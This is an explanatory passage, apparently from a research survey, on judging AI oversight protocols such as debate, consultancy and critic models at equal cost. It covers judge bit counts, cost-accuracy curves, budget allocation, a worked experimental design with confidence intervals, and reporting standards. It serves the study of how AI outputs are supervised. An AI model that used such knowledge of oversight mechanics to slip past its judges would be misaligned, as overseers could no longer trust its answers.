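The debaters can also consult human judgement, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only the judge's requests as human time, because they assume the models have learned to predict what people would say. After training, nobody gives human feedback, but the two models still debate, and the user trusts the answer unless the opponent finds a flaw. Each answer therefore still requires running a second model, unlike the single sampled answer Kenton describes.

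Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count only the bits that the judge reads. In one of their protocols, a debater called Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and her opponent, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it. If the computation has *m* steps, the judge needs to read at most

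log₂(*m*) + 3

bits. For a computation of about a million steps, that is 23 bits from a transcript of more than a million.

Limiting the transcript to the length of an ordinary consultancy would make this protocol impossible, even though it takes almost none of the judge's time. Equal transcript length is a sensible control when the judge reads every word, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments, but it is a poor measure of cost when the debaters direct the judge to one small part. The theory assumes that the honest debater plays perfectly and that the judge checks the chosen step without error, so the 23 bits are of little use for estimating how long a person would take to settle a real dispute.

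A protocol with a single speaker can also need few human judgements under some conditions. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction *ε* of the human judgements change, so the judge can check a random sample of them. In one of their protocols, the number of checks grows in proportion to 1/*ε*. If changing 1% of the judgements would not alter the result, the judge needs on the order of a hundred checks, whether the computation used ten thousand judgements or a million. The protocol is secure only against a speaker with realistic limits on its computing power.

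Chen and colleagues argue that debate depends on two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. Their method avoids the second model but does not work for results that depend on every judgement being right. In these theories, human judgements are the main scarce resource, and computation only has to stay within reasonable bounds. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) likewise aims to use as few human judgements as possible. An experimenter with human judges could apply this by reporting how many claims the judge checked.

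### Comparing protocols over a range of budgets

The simplest comparison at equal cost gives both protocols the same budget and records which judge is more accurate. One budget can be misleading, however, because the better protocol may change as the budget grows. A cost-accuracy curve avoids this by plotting judge accuracy against the cost of the protocol as its settings vary. For each budget *B*, the relevant figure is

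*best accuracy*(*B*) = the highest accuracy of any setting that costs at most *B*.

This figure cannot fall as *B* rises, because a user can always leave money unspent, but the accuracy of a particular method can. Weak judges, for example, became less accurate in longer debates. Emadi stresses that the best setting tested in an experiment may not be the best available at the same price.

When two curves cross, neither protocol is better at every compute budget. *PACE* highlights an example from the study that equalised requested thinking tokens, in which groups of models debated without a separate judge. With 100 thinking tokens, debate was 7.7 percentage points more accurate than a single model. At 500 tokens it was 1.2 points less accurate, and from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens it trailed by 2.3 to 3.5 points. The models' reasoning was cut short at 100 tokens, so debate's lead there may show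 only that an unreasonably small token allowance harms it less.

A method may also be unable to use all the tokens it is allowed. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gave a single model ten times its usual output limit and told it to work carefully and verify its answer. On a set of hard exam questions, a Qwen model reached 66.7% accuracy with 619 tokens, while a debate among models reached 60.7% with 17,401. The single model stopped long before its limit, so making both methods use the same number of tokens would have meant padding its answer. The different instructions may explain some of the gain, and on hard arithmetic problems the same instructions made another model perform worse.

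For oversight protocols, Elasky and colleagues' figures supply a few points on such a curve. The table gives the cost per problem and the share of verdicts that were wrong, for the three pairs of models where debate helped:

| What the judge reads | Qwen, code | Gemini, logic | Claude, logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | $0.016, 21.7% wrong | $0.06, 24.2% wrong | $0.43, 37.0% wrong |
| Answer and critic's opening | $0.021, 11.3% wrong | $0.13, 9.2% wrong | $0.76, 20.0% wrong |
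| Consultancy | $0.035, 19.5% wrong | $0.22, 19.2% wrong | $1.48, 30.3% wrong |
| Full debate | $0.059, 12.1% wrong | $0.49, 8.3% wrong | $1.55, 19.3% wrong |

In all three columns, consultancy costs more than the critic's opening and leads to more errors, so it is never the best of these four options. This is stronger evidence for the critic than a comparison at equal cost would give. This result applies only to the settings tested, and simpler instructions made the consultancy judge considerably better on code.

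A buyer can also start from a target error rate and look for the cheapest protocol that reaches it. With the Gemini models, the critic's opening is enough to keep errors below 10%, at 13 cents per problem, while keeping them below 9% takes a full debate at 49 cents. Over 120 problems, the full debate cost about $44 more and reduced the number of errors from eleven to ten, a difference that could easily be luck. Experimenters should therefore report an interval for the cost of reaching a target, not just a single price.

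### How to divide a budget

Comparing protocols at equal budgets is fair only if each protocol divides its budget well. In an invented example from Emadi, a system has 12 units for generating answers and choosing one of them. Each answer uses one unit and has a 20% chance of being right. A selection method that uses little of the budget leaves enough for ten answers, and the system returns a right answer 58% of the time. A better method uses more and leaves enough for only six answers, but the success rate rises to 70%. Similarly, a debate with fewer drafts and a better judge may beat one that spends its whole budget on drafts.

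Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, compared four ways of using Claude Sonnet 4 with the same number of tokens on 15 hard programming tasks. Best-of-N sampling levelled off at a pass rate of 86.7%, even though the selector could run the tests that decided the score. A proposer that revised its program after a reviewer had read the test failures passed every task. Within that method, the pass rate rose as the proposer got a larger share of the tokens.

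The result shows that the split matters, but the methods did not have the same information. The reviewer could see which input had failed and what the program should have returned, and the same tests then decided the score. The selector in best-of-N could only reject failing programs. A comparison of oversight protocols would make the same mistake if it let the debaters, but not the consultant, run code or read a story.

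### A worked design for a fair experiment

An experimenter might want to know whether debate or open consultancy gives better verdicts for the same money when a model is the judge. The numbers in this design are illustrative.

Before seeing any results, the experimenter fixes three budgets of 10 cents, 50 cents and $2 per verdict, and a dated price list. The budget covers everything a user would pay for, including discarded drafts, private reasoning, scoring calls and the judge's own tokens. It does not cover tuning or repeated runs that serve only the experiment. Because the amount of reasoning varies by question, a setting qualifies if its average cost is within the budget.

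The experimenter then tunes both protocols on 300 questions, trying twenty settings for each protocol at each budget. The settings vary the number of rounds, the length of speeches, the number of drafts, the judge's instructions and the number of verdicts. The two protocols can end up with different settings. The experimenter should also test three other methods at the same budgets: judging the answer alone, a second consultant and a plain vote. Any of them might beat both main protocols.

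Both protocols then answer the same 1,000 new questions, using their best setting for each budget, so neither gets a harder set. The questions need to be new because the best of twenty settings will have scored well in tuning partly by luck. Questions from the same story should all go in either the tuning set or the test set.

With one verdict per question, let *b* be the share of questions that only the debate judge gets right and *c* the share that only the consultancy judge gets right. Debate's lead is *b* − *c*, and its standard error on *n* questions is

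√((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*).

If debate reaches 80% and consultancy 75%, with *b* = 12% and *c* = 7%, the lead is 5 points and its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 7.7. Testing the protocols on separate sets of 1,000 questions would widen the interval to about 1.3 to 8.7. The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If several questions are about the same story, the experimenter can resample whole stories many times and see how much the lead varies. For assigned consultancy, the score on each question is the average of its two verdicts, and resampling works the same way.

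With human judges, each story needs a different judge for each protocol. The experimenter can assign judges at random and give each a similar mix of protocols. The interval then has to allow for differences between people as well as between stories.

A difference that is not statistically significant does not prove that two protocols are equally good. To support that claim, the experimenter chooses an equivalence margin in advance, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. With a margin of 3 points, the protocols count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3. Three possible results show how this works, assuming that exactly one judge is right on 19% of questions at every budget:

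| Budget per verdict | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead and 95% interval, points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 70.0% | 74.0% | −4.0 (−6.7 to −1.3) | Consultancy is better |
| $0.50 | 77.0% | 76.5% | +0.5 (−2.2 to +3.2) | Undecided |
| $2.00 | 82.0% | 77.0% | +5.0 (+2.3 to +7.7) | Debate is better |

The curves cross near 50 cents. At that budget the protocols look almost equal, but the confidence interval for their difference extends past the equivalence margin. Narrowing the interval to 1.5 points on either side would take about 3,200 questions. The experimenter also needs to correct for multiple tests, because there are three comparisons. Elasky and colleagues applied such a correction to their main results and compared the protocols on the same questions.

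Experimenters also need a rule for failed runs. In one condition of *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, 6 of 72 debates did not produce a complete transcript, while every double consultancy did. If the judge were right in 80% of the 66 finished debates, counting the failures as wrong would lower accuracy to 73%. Experimenters can count failures as wrong, or rerun them and add the cost of the reruns, but they should not drop them without saying so.

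### What to report

Emadi proposes that every study publish a record of the resources, information and procedure behind its score, and mark any missing quantity as unknown. For a comparison of oversight protocols, that record should contain:

- judge accuracy at each budget, with intervals for the differences between protocols, and separate figures for right and wrong answers
- the average cost per verdict and how much it varied, with the prices and their date
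- tokens read at full price, tokens read from a cache, visible tokens written and private reasoning tokens, listed separately for speakers, scorers and judges
- the number of calls, including discarded drafts, scoring calls, retries and failures
- minutes of human judging, the wage, and the number of verdicts and fact-checks
- the time from question to verdict, and which calls ran in parallel
- the number of rounds, the actual length of the speeches, the number of drafts and the full instructions
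- what each speaker, scorer and judge could see, including any tools
- the settings tried during tuning and the cost of trying them
- for assigned consultancy, the cost of one run and the cost of the two runs used to measure it
- any training costs, and the number of later uses over which the study spreads them.
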